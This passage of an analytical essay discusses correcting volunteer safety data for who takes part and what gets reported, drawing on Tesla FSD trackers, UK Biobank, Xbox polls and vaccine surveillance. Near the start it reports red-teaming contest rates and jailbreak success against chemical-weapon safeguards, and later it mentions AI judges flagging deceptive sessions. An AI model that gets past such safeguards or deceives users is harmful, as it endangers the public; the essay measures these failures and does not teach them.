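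Each violation proves that a failure can happen and gives the developer a recorded example to inspect and try to prevent.

Zou reports one violation in every 25 chats, but the contestants were skilled and had incentives to cause violations, so this rate is almost useless for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter one. Better prizes or more experienced contestants would raise the rate. Reusing a trick that worked would also raise it, and Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

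Even the finding that every agent failed is little help in comparing them. At one violation per 25 chats, 60,000 violations imply about 1.5 million chats, or 30,000 per agent if the chats were spread evenly. An agent that committed a violation only once in 10,000 chats would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once, so the finding would rarely distinguish it from an agent that committed one in every ten.

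Attacks collected in public contests are more useful for comparing models when someone other than the contestants runs the test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes the attacks in the company's private benchmarks from 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. On its test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. As with Arena's 735 requests, volunteers supply the material and a fixed procedure produces the verdicts. The percentages measure resistance only to those attacks, so a model trained against the same techniques may get a low figure and still be vulnerable to a new one.

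Contests can provide strong evidence of safety when contestants find no failures. If thousands of capable people competed for a good prize and none could make an agent leak a password, that would be much stronger evidence than the same number of uneventful sessions with visitors who never tried.

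## Correcting for who takes part

If a volunteer dataset contains too much highway driving or too few people over 55, and we know by how much, we can recalculate the result to match the mix in the target population. Epidemiologists and pollsters have several methods for this, and nearly all require the analyst to know which group each participant or mile belongs to and how large that group is in the target population.

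### Standardising the mix of roads

Suppose FSD has one critical disengagement per 1,000 miles in cities and one per 4,000 miles on highways. If owners drive 30% of their miles in cities, the overall figure is about 2,100 miles per critical disengagement. If the city share rises to 60%, the figure drops by about a third, to about 1,430, even though the software hasn't changed.

Standardisation removes this effect by applying one fixed mix of roads to every version:

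standardised rate = Σ w_k × r_k

Here r_k is the failure rate on road type *k*, and w_k is that road type's share of the chosen mix. In both periods, a mix with 30% city driving gives a rate of 0.3/1,000 + 0.7/4,000, or one failure per 2,105 miles. The analyst has to average failures per mile and then invert the result. Averaging miles per failure would give 3,100, which is too high.

When an update helps on one kind of road and hurts on another, the choice of mix can determine whether it looks better or worse overall. Suppose a new version fails once per 2,000 miles on both city roads and highways. With 30% city driving, it looks 5% worse than the old version (2,000 miles per failure against 2,105), and with 60% it looks 40% better. Publishing the city and highway rates separately lets readers apply their own mix.

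*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) applies standardisation to Tesla's safety reports from 2018 to 2021. In those reports, the crash rate looked 43% lower on Autopilot than in manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. But the paper cites a study of instrumented cars, mostly Teslas, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30% of manual miles.

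Tesla did not publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall borrowed a ratio from a national study that had recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If the freeway rate is 1, the expected rate is 0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 for Autopilot's mix of roads and 0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71 for the manual mix. Autopilot's crash rate would therefore be 37% lower than the manual rate even if the software had no effect on safety. Goodall's full adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%.

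That 10% depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. Repeating the short calculation with other ratios gives these results:

| Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate, compared with manual driving |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% lower |
| 1.5 | 26% lower |
| 2.01 | 9% lower |
| 3 | 20% higher |

The first row is a real possibility. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and in the national study airbag crashes were slightly more common per mile on freeways (29 per 100 million miles, compared with 26 elsewhere). But those rates come from only about nine crashes, so they are a poor basis for an adjustment. Goodall instead used a broader class of serious and police-reportable crashes. The calculation shows that Tesla's 43% was not a fair comparison, but it can't establish that the true advantage was 10%.

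Measuring crash rates separately for each road type avoids the need to use a ratio from elsewhere. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, calculated human crash rates for freeways and for surface streets in several American urban areas, so analysts can compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same kind of road. Road type is only one of the conditions that have to match. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also lists geography, operating conditions and the limits within which the system is designed to work.

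Standardisation also does not correct for differences within each group. The tracker counts both a quiet suburban street and a crowded city junction as "city" driving. Tesla reports collision rates separately for four classes of road and still warns that confounding may remain within each class.

To standardise the tracker's figures, an analyst would need the city share of the miles on each version. Roth's figure of about 62% may be right for the database as a whole, but it can't be right for version 14.3, which had one critical disengagement per 853 city miles and one per 1,750 miles overall. If more than 49% of that version's miles had been in cities, the city disengagements alone would outnumber the total.

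### Weighting people by their chance of taking part

Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to participants from groups that were less likely to take part. Arena applies the same method to pairs of models, using the probability it sets for each pair to appear. For a tracker of Tesla owners, an analyst has to estimate the probability that an owner will join, because nobody sets it.

In an invented example, 20,000 of 100,000 FSD owners are enthusiasts. One in 100 enthusiasts and one in 2,000 other owners join the tracker, so it has 200 enthusiasts and 40 others. Every owner drives 1,000 miles. Enthusiasts log one critical disengagement per 2,000 miles and the others log one per 500, so the tracker's raw average is 1,333 miles per critical disengagement. Inverse probability weighting counts each enthusiast 100 times and each of the others 2,000 times. This lowers the average to 588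 miles, the same as if every owner had taken part.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends mostly on 40 people. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where *w* is each participant's weight. Here it gives 62, so the 240 drivers provide about as much information as 62 from a random sample.

The corrected figure is right only if the 40 ordinary owners resemble the other 79,960. If most of the 40 joined after a frightening drive, weighting makes the result worse by counting each of those drives 2,000 times. Every kind of owner must also have some chance of taking part. Weighting can't correct for the lack of Manhattan drivers, for example, if none of them have joined.

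The best test of the method comes from UK Biobank, a British health study that only 5.5% of invited people joined. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. They took a sample of census records and kept only people of the right age who lived near one of the study's 22 assessment centres. They estimated each volunteer's chance of taking part from characteristics that both sources recorded, including education, health, housing and the number of cars in the household.

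| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Owns a home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |

The researchers also checked 21 relationships between pairs of characteristics. All were biased among the volunteers, and some had the wrong sign. For example, volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, but in the census, older people were about five percentage points more likely to report it. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no characteristics.

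The 87% figure overstates how well the correction works, because the researchers tested it on the same characteristics they had used to build the weights. When they recalculated the weights without the two characteristics whose relationship they were measuring, the correction removed about 69% of the bias. This second figure better indicates how the method performs on an outcome that no census records, such as a disengagement. It may still be too high for a tracker, since health and housing are closely related to the characteristics that remained in the model.

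Weighting also reduced the information in the study to that of a representative sample about 32% as large, or roughly 157,000 people instead of 491,000. Another set of weights, from *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, ranged from 0.02 to 50, so one volunteer could count 2,500 times as much as another. UK Biobank is large enough to remain useful after such losses, but a tracker with 387 testers that lost the same proportion would be left with the equivalent of about 124, most of whom would have no critical disengagements on the newest version.

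These results qualify the reassuring finding of Batty, Gale and colleagues that risk factors for death look much the same in UK Biobank as in more representative surveys. Van Alten and colleagues point out that those surveys had response rates of about 68%, so their participants may have been unusual too. Most links between lifestyle and death changed little after weighting, but physical inactivity was an exception. Inactive volunteers had a death rate 34% higher than the most active before weighting and 103% higher after. Nobody has a full count to show which figure is closer to the truth, but who volunteers can clearly affect one comparison even when it has little effect on others in the same data.

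Owner trackers have no equivalent of the census. Tesla knows who uses FSD, where and how much, but the tracker's organizers do not. Van Alten and colleagues advise anyone planning a volunteer study to collect characteristics that a census also records. A tracker could ask for each contributor's state, car model and length of experience with FSD. Its organizers could then correct for who takes part if Tesla or a regulator later supplied the totals for all FSD users.

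### Poststratification and the Xbox polls

Weighting by group works poorly when a group has only one or two participants. Multilevel regression with poststratification deals with this in two steps. A statistical model first estimates the result in each small group, or cell, using information from similar cells. The analyst then averages the cells according to their size in the target population:

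estimate = Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j

Here ŷ_j is the estimated result in cell *j*, and N_j is the number of people in that cell in the population.

The first step matters most in cells with few respondents. Suppose a cell contains two older women from Ohio, and both support the same candidate. The raw estimate is 100%, which isn't credible. If the model predicts 50% support from the women's age, sex, state and other characteristics, and gives that prediction as much weight as 20 respondents, the estimate becomes (2 + 10)/22, or 55%. In a cell with 2,000 respondents, the same prediction would barely change the estimate.

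The method's best-known success used a badly skewed sample. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, used 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox users, collected in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

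The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Each cell had only about two respondents, so the estimates depended heavily on the regression. The researchers took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the 2012 vote, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC, was 2.5 points. Even the estimate for women aged 65 and over, who rarely own an Xbox, was within one point of the 2012 exit poll.

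The adjustment succeeded because the respondents had reported their party and their previous vote, which predict a person's next vote very well. Whether someone plays video games matters much less once an analyst knows those two facts. Wang and colleagues published the method after the election, when they already knew the result. They used only population data available beforehand, but a forecast published in advance would have been a harder test.

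For a driver-assistance system, nobody has identified characteristics that predict failures as well as party affiliation predicts a vote. State and road type would help, but the missing information is often more specific, such as whether a driver avoids one bad junction. Two drivers of the same age, in the same town and with the same car, could differ tenfold in how often they encounter failures.

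### A preference ranking with census weights

HUMAINE, the ranking that Petrova and colleagues built at Prolific, applies poststratification to AI models. It gives every AI model a baseline score plus an adjustment for each group of voters. The score for the whole population is

θ_pop = θ + α (ū_age + ū_ethnicity + ū_politics)

where θ is the baseline and each ū is the average adjustment across the groups on that dimension, weighted by their census shares. The constant α, about 0.58, keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one.

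Like the Xbox model, HUMAINE has to pool information across groups. Each of its 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and 28 models form 378 pairs, so a typical group judged each pair only five to seven times. The formula adds the three adjustments together instead of estimating a separate one for every combination, so it would miss, for example, a preference that only older Hispanic Republicans shared.

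Weighting votes to match the census could easily reverse a close result on a public arena. Suppose model A wins 56% of its battles against model B among voters under 35, 50% among those aged 35 to 54 and 45% among older voters. If the three groups cast 65%, 25% and 10% of the votes, A wins 53.4% and leads by about 24 rating points. If their shares were 30%, 32% and 38%, closer to those in an adult population, A would win 49.9%. Arena can't make this correction because its public votes don't include voters' ages. It could standardise by subject, since it already labels its prompts, or ask a random sample of voters a few questions about themselves.

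HUMAINE's weights cover only the three dimensions in the formula and leave out sex and education, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge. The dataset has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, but more votes from the same pool of paid participants do not make that pool more representative.

Weighting also cannot help when participants have seen no difference to report. They chose a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Most had chatted about subjects such as health, sport or cooking, and neither model had done anything that would reveal a difference in safety, so even a perfectly representative sample would have had the same problem. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with conversations designed to bring out such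 differences.

### Comparing drivers with themselves

An analyst who only wants to know whether one version is better than another can compare each driver's record on both, without estimating who takes part. Lasting differences between drivers, such as a hard commute or a cautious temperament, then cancel out. Medical researchers use this design, called the self-controlled case series, to check whether a vaccine's side effects cluster in the weeks after a dose.

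Suppose ten drivers cover the same distance on an old version and a new one:

| Number of drivers | Critical disengagements each, old version | Critical disengagements each, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The total falls from 13 to 6, or by 54%. If a driver covers different distances on the two versions, the analyst calculates the share of that driver's disengagements expected on the new version. If the new version's failure rate is θ times the old one's, and the driver covers m₁ miles on the old version and m₂ on the new, the expected share is θm₂/(m₁ + θm₂). The driver's own failure rate doesn't appear in this expression. The analyst chooses the θ that best fits all the drivers.

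The comparison can omit drivers with no disengagements on either version, because they add no information about the ratio. Omitting drivers who had disengagements on only one version is a serious mistake. In the example, it would remove the four drivers who each went from two to none and the two who each went from none to one. The remaining four went from five disengagements to four in total, so the measured improvement would shrink from 54% to 20%. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the result determines who stays in the comparison.

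Comparing drivers with themselves also can't separate the effect of a software update from other changes over time. Everyone drives the old version first, so winter weather, growing trust or a new job can look like an effect of the update. When Tesla releases a version in stages, an analyst can reduce this problem by checking whether drivers still waiting for it show the same change in the same weeks.

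### The version 14 dispute

In 2026 Gordon Johnson, an investment analyst at GLJ Research, used the FSD Community Tracker to argue that the performance of Tesla's software had collapsed. He cited a fall in city miles per critical disengagement from 4,109, at version 14.1's peak in October 2025, to 809 after version 14.2 rolled out. In an analysis that June, Roth rejected this reading and attributed the fall mainly to sparse early data. Roth found no general regression but identified one bad build, 14.3.2.

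The two accounts seem to disagree even about the peak, but Johnson's is correct and Roth's text has the wrong label. The text gives the peak as about 9,300 city miles, whereas the code behind Roth's charts labels 9,263 as the figure for all roads and lists 4,109 separately for cities.

In Roth's data, the city figure fell by 83% between versions 14.1 and 14.2, from 4,109 to 696, and the overall figure fell by 82%. A shift from highway to city driving after the rollout can't account for the drop, because it would have lowered the overall figure and left the city figure level. A shift to harder city streets could still account for it.

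Roth's preferred explanation, sparse data, is plausible, but it depends on the number of critical disengagements, which neither account gives. If there was one in the 4,109 city miles, the 95% interval would extend down to about 740 miles, and chance could explain Johnson's 809. If the figure came from two disengagements in 8,218 miles, the interval would extend down only to about 1,140 miles, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

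Newcomers from version 14.2's free trial, which reached about 1.5 million cars, could also have lowered the figure. Roth called this explanation "falsified" because leaving out testers with fewer than 50 miles changed the share of clean drives by no more than half a percentage point. But drives that weren't clean are so rare that half a point can mean a 50% increase in their share, from 1.0% to 1.5%.

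The largest relative change was on version 14.1, where 0.2% of drives by testers with at least 50 miles had a critical disengagement, compared with 0.6% of drives by all testers. At about 18 miles per drive, those rates correspond to roughly 9,000 and 3,000 miles per critical disengagement, so the famous peak fits only the first group. With everyone included, the fall to version 14.2's 1,642 miles would be about 45% rather than 82%. A few short-term testers with one bad drive each could have made that difference, which supports Roth's point about sparse data but undermines the claim that the filter "changes nothing".

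The 50-mile filter is a weak way to exclude newcomers. A new user with an 18-mile commute passes 50 miles on the third drive, so most people who used their free month regularly would count as experienced. Roth also concludes that the wider rollout added more varied driving conditions, which reintroduces the rejected explanation.

Roth's evidence against a regression is a comparison of the same 17 drivers' results on versions 13 and 14. They gained 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. If each driver had been equally likely to do better or worse, a count at least that high would still occur about 7% of the time.

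This comparison selects on the outcome, because Roth treated a record with no critical disengagements as missing data. That excluded the clearest decliners, who went from none to several, along with the clearest improvers. A record with none is a valid result, and counting it as 100% clean drives would bring both groups back into the comparison.

Including only drivers who had a critical disengagement on both versions can hide a large improvement. Suppose every driver makes 50 drives on each version, and the true share of drives with a critical disengagement falls from 3.5% to 1%, about what the tracker shows for versions 13.2 and 14.3. Only a third of the drivers would have a critical disengagement on both versions. Among them, the share would fall from 4.2% to 2.5%. That gain of 1.7 points is almost the same as Roth's average of 1.6, so his result is compatible with a drop of more than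 70% in the true share across all drivers.

Selection can also make performance appear to change when it hasn't, if drivers drive different amounts on the two versions. If 2% of drives on both versions truly have a critical disengagement, drivers who made 100 drives on the old version and 25 on the new one would appear to get worse, from 2.3% to 5.0%. This happens because drivers with no critical disengagements are left out, and a single one in 25 drives is already 4%.

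Even if done perfectly, Roth's comparison could not test Johnson's claim that version 14.2 was worse than 14.1, because Roth compared version 13 with version 14 as a whole. If the software improved greatly with 14.1 and then lost half that gain in 14.2, version 14 would still look better than version 13.

The case against build 14.3.2 is stronger because it is based on events that happen more often. The share of drives with any disengagement doubled, and excluding the low-mileage testers barely changed that increase, so occasional users did not cause it.

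The data also support a substantial improvement since version 13.2. City miles per critical disengagement rose from 217 to 696 on version 14.2 and 853 on version 14.3, and the figures for all roads rose by a similar factor of three to four. Roth's claim of a five- to eightfold gain is too high, since the 1,500 to 2,000 miles that Roth considers realistic for version 14 is only 3.4 to 4.5 times the 444 miles for version 13.2. Part of the measured gain may come from drivers' growing trust, but the free trial probably made version 14 look worse than it would have with the old contributors.

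The monthly figures give Johnson some support. Across all versions, the share of drives with a critical disengagement fell from 11.4% in August 2025 to 0.8% in December, then rose to 1.8% by May 2026. Without the number of drives in each month, we can't tell whether the rise is more than chance, but it is far smaller than the earlier fall.

Data from 20 early-access drivers who each drove 1,000 miles on version 14.1 and another 1,000 on 14.2 could settle whether the drop came from the software or from newcomers. If the published figures for all roads are right, these drivers together would have had about two critical disengagements on 14.1 and 12 on 14.2, a difference that two equally good versions would rarely produce. If the drop came from newcomers, the 20 drivers would have had about two on each version.

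## Correcting for what is reported

Even a tracker that every FSD owner joined would give the wrong failure rate if drivers forgot some critical takeovers and marked harmless ones as critical. Drug regulators have dealt with this kind of error for decades, because they learn of many side effects only when a patient or doctor chooses to report them. Epidemiologists have developed methods for drawing conclusions from such reports. No published work appears to apply these methods to the FSD Community Tracker or to Arena.

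### How regulators use voluntary reports

*Passive surveillance* is monitoring that relies on people to send in reports. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which covers medicines as well as vaccines.

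These systems are good at picking up new, unusual and rare problems, because they cover a whole country and a doctor can report something that nobody had thought to ask about. They rarely yield a rate, because a rate needs a complete count of the events and a count of the people exposed. The number of people who received a vaccine is usually not available, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. The VAERS data guide adds that only a small fraction of adverse events are reported, and that serious events are probably more likely to be reported than sore arms. MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on information regarding the population of the UK* (2021) rules out using Yellow Card data to calculate rates or to compare the safety of two products.

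An owner tracker has an advantage over both schemes because its contributors also log uneventful miles. Its data can therefore be used to calculate a rate for the logged drives, although reporting errors still distort that rate.

Publicity can change the number of reports even when the product hasn't changed. New Zealand authorities received an average of 6 reports a month about the antidepressant venlafaxine before the media covered patients' switch to a generic version. During four months of television coverage, they received an average of 79 a month, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding Following a Generic Medication Switch*. The coverage may have changed what patients felt as well as what they reported, since people who expect side effects are more likely to notice them.

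A real problem can attract publicity too, so a surge of reports after news coverage isn't proof of a false alarm. *Spontaneous reporting to regulatory authorities* (2022) examined European reports of a rare blood clot in the brain after COVID-19 vaccination. Between March and October 2021, the total rose from 0 to 443 for AstraZeneca's vaccine and from 2 to 315 for Pfizer's, and most of the reports came after the reaction had made the news. The totals were fairly similar, but 41% of the AstraZeneca cases also involved a low platelet count, compared with 3% of the Pfizer cases, and publicity is much less likely to explain that difference. A tracker that stored video or sensor data with each report would allow the same kind of check.

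Public records of AI failures also have this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that the AI Incident Database, which relies on the public and the media, receives more reports when AI gets more attention. It also predicts that individual incidents will attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this second effect is much larger.

### One alarm that held up and one that did not

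RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which part of the bowel folds into itself.

The count alone was not alarming. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June 1. The first weeks after those doses total about 29,000 infant-years. At the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 cases would occur in that time by chance. VAERS had 11 cases that occurred within a week of a dose among infants vaccinated by that date.

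CDC investigated anyway, because it knew that many cases go unreported and because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early data from Minnesota and northern California also suggested a link, and on July 16 CDC recommended postponing the vaccine. Larger studies then confirmed the danger. One compared 429 affected infants with 1,763 others. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop the condition three to seven days after the first dose, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

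Publicity made the record more complete in this case. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August. CDC estimated that about half of cases went unreported, which would mean about 220 cases in all. The 15 reports that raised the alarm would then be only about 7% of the total, although a few of the other infants had not yet fallen ill.

Menactra, a meningitis vaccine, had a similar start. In October 2005 VAERS had five reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in people who had received it. By September 2006 there were 17, according to Scully's *Update on Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Menactra® Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine*, and the data then available suggested a small increase in risk. Later studies did not confirm this. *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020) describes two evaluations that found no cases in the six weeks after 2.3 million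 doses. Any extra risk was probably below 0.66 cases per million people vaccinated, and in 2010 the government's vaccine advisers dropped their precaution for people with a history of the syndrome.

Fifteen reports led to the withdrawal of one vaccine, but 17 reports did not lead to the withdrawal of the other. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases by the number of reports, but they could with studies that also counted people without the illness. Similarly, a cluster of tracker reports about railway crossings would be a good reason to test the car at crossings or ask Tesla for its records, but a poor basis for estimating how often the car fails there.

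### The proportional reporting ratio

When nobody knows how many people took a drug, analysts can still check whether one complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) cites the unknown number of users as the reason for this approach. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the complaint's share of reports for one drug with its share for all other drugs.

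Suppose drivers send in these reports about a new software build and its predecessors:

| | Phantom braking | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New build | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Other builds | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Phantom braking makes up 30% of the reports on the new build and 10% of the reports on the others, so

ratio = (30/100) / (50/500) = 3

Analysts often require a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) applied these thresholds to VAERS. The invented build meets all three thresholds, with a chi-squared value of about 27.

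Underreporting that applies equally to every complaint does not change the ratio. If owners of the new build logged only half of their complaints of each type, phantom braking would still account for 30% of reports (15 of 50), but a rate per mile would be half its true value.

But a high ratio doesn't mean the fault has become more common. Suppose the new build's 100 reports came from 30,000 miles and the other builds' 500 from 50,000. Phantom braking would then occur once per 1,000 miles on both the new build and the others, while other complaints would have dropped from one per 111 miles to one per 429 on the new build. The new build would be the better software, and its ratio would be high because it had fewer complaints of other kinds.

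A surge in another complaint can also hide or exaggerate a real signal, even if phantom braking happens as often as before. If a navigation fault added 200 reports to the new build, phantom braking would make up 30 of its 300 reports, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1. If an unrelated fault instead added 500 reports to the other builds, the ratio would rise from 3 to 6.

Pharmacologists use the term "masking" when other reports hide a signal. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, looked for masking in three large databases after a surge of reports about COVID-19 vaccines. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* found no high ratio for transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, in European data from 2021 to 2023, although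 the official product information for two of the vaccines already listed it. The likely explanation given in the study is that almost 98% of the reports were about COVID-19 vaccines.

FSD build 14.3.2 would be a difficult case for this method. Roth attributes both phantom braking and navigation failures to it, so each complaint would partly mask the other. An analyst could reduce the problem by removing navigation reports from every build before calculating the phantom braking ratio. The same build also introduced a prompt asking drivers why they took over, which may have changed how they describe their takeovers.

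Because the tracker records mileage, its analysts should look first at the rate of phantom braking per mile. The ratio would be more useful for sources that contain only complaints, such as owners' forums. Arena could apply it to the corrections users type to its agents, for example to see whether an unusual share of the complaints about one model concern deleted files.

### Estimating what nobody logged

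*Capture-recapture* estimates how many events are missing from two incomplete lists by looking at how far the lists overlap. Suppose one list has 100 critical takeovers and another has 80, with 20 on both. The first list caught 20 of the 80 events on the second, or a quarter. If it was equally good at catching the events that the second list missed, its 100 entries are a quarter of all events:

total = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400

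The lists include 160 different events between them, so another 240 would be on neither. The estimated total depends heavily on the 20 matches, and chance alone gives it a 95% interval of very roughly 260 to 510.

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used the method on RotaShield. It linked VAERS to the two follow-up studies by birth date, sex, state and the dates of vaccination and diagnosis. It found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of all cases. Similar work on road injuries has found larger gaps. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a French study that multiplied the police count by 3.4 after comparing it with a medical registry.

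*Counting the Uncounted* also names the two assumptions that fail most often. One is that the lists are independent, so that being on one doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. The other is that every event is equally easy to catch. Both would fail if the same enthusiasts supplied two trackers, as this invented example shows:

| Who had the takeover | All critical takeovers | On list A | On list B | On both |
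|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 50 | 36 | 18 |
| Other owners | 1,100 | 50 | 44 | 2 |
| Total | 1,200 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The totals on the lists are the same as before, so the formula again gives 400, but the true number is 1,200. Enthusiasts log so many of their takeovers that they produce nearly all the matches, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Calculating the two groups separately gives the right answer, 100 for the enthusiasts and 1,100 for the others. However, the 1,100 is based on only two matches, and a third would lower it to 733.

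The estimate can also be too high. If drivers who reported an event to one tracker didn't bother to report it to the other, there might be only 10 matches, and the estimate would double to 800. An analyst who failed to recognize five of the 20 matches, perhaps because drivers entered the wrong times, would get 533.

Keen owners may well use both the FSD Community Tracker and Teslascope's newer dashboard, so a better second list than the dashboard would come from people who had no part in the tracker. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this design for software flaws. One team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds in place, and then a separate testing team searches the same code. For FSD, researchers could recruit a random sample of owners, record their drives and check how many of their critical takeovers also appear on the tracker. Owners who had never heard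 of the tracker would supply no matches, so the study would need a large sample, but it would no longer depend on enthusiasts alone.

Every entry must also be a real event. If two AI judges each listed deceptive sessions on Arena, their false alarms would rarely coincide. These false alarms would lengthen the lists without adding many matches, which would inflate the estimate. Someone would have to confirm the flagged sessions first. Even then, both judges would probably catch the obvious deceptions and miss the subtle ones, which would lower the estimate.

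### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the product cannot affect. If it changes when the product does, something about the people or their reporting has changed.

Drug reporting during the pandemic is a rough example. COVID-19 vaccines can't make unrelated medicines more dangerous, but British reports about other products rose from about 40,000 a year before the pandemic to about 64,000 in 2021. The MHRA, which also received 425,000 reports about the vaccines that year, attributes the rise to greater awareness of the Yellow Card reporting scheme. In Slovakia, total reports in early 2021 were about five times the usual annual number, but reports about medicines did not change significantly, according to *Analysis of spontaneous reports of suspected adverse reactions after vaccination against COVID-19 in Slovakia*. Slovaks apparently became more willing to report problems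 with the new vaccines, but not problems in general.

A tracker could ask its contributors to log every time they see another car run a red light, whether or not FSD is on. Tesla's software doesn't affect how often other cars do this. The number logged per mile would depend on where people drive, how closely they watch the road and how willing they are to make an entry, all of which also affect the count of critical disengagements.

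Suppose contributors log 5 such sightings per 1,000 miles on one version and 10 on the next, while their critical disengagements per mile triple. The doubled sightings would suggest that drivers had moved to busier roads or become more diligent about logging. Dividing the threefold rise in disengagements by the twofold rise in sightings would leave a 1.5-fold rise. That correction is valid only if the change in roads or diligence affected both kinds of entry equally, so it is safer to use the control to detect such a change than to adjust for it exactly.

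After every major update, the tracker could show contributors the same ten dashcam clips and ask them to classify each takeover. This would test whether drivers have changed their idea of what counts as critical, which sightings of other cars can't reveal. If contributors called six of the clips critical in January and only four in June, their standards would have shifted, and a lower failure rate in June would deserve less trust. Some drivers would remember their earlier answers, so it would be better to draw the clips at random from a larger fixed set.

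Arena already has something close to a negative control in the unchanged models that revealed its voters' rising standards.

### Quantitative bias analysis

*Quantitative bias analysis* puts a number on each suspected error and recalculates the result. For the tracker, two numbers matter most. One is the share of critical takeovers that drivers log, *s*. The other is the share of logged critical takeovers that really were critical, *p*. Then

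corrected miles per event = reported miles per event × s / p

Roth put the tracker's figure for version 14 at about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement. Suppose drivers log 60% of critical disengagements, and 90% of the disengagements they log as critical really are. Then 90 of every 100 logged disengagements are critical, and those 90 are 60% of a true total of 150. The 100 logged disengagements represent 195,000 miles, so the corrected figure is 195,000/150, or 1,300 miles per critical disengagement.

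Nobody knows the real values of *s* and *p*. Other assumptions give these results:

| Share of critical takeovers that drivers log | 50% of logged events truly critical | 70% truly critical | 90% truly critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,170 miles | 836 miles | 650 miles |
| 60% | 2,340 miles | 1,671 miles | 1,300 miles |
| 90% | 3,510 miles | 2,507 miles | 1,950 miles |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest. The published figure can be right even when both errors are large, if they cancel out, as they do at 90% and 90%.

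An analyst can also give each assumption a range and have a computer draw values from it at random. If *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and *p* anywhere from 70% to 95%, the median result is about 1,420 miles, and 95% of results fall between about 920 and 2,030. This range covers only the two reporting errors, and chance and self-selection would widen it.

The definition of "truly critical" can matter more than either percentage. A *p* of 90% is believable if the term means a neutral reviewer would have called the situation unsafe. If it means the car would have crashed without the takeover, *p* could be below 1%, and the corrected figure could be hundreds of thousands of miles. Anyone who publishes a corrected figure needs to say which event it counts.

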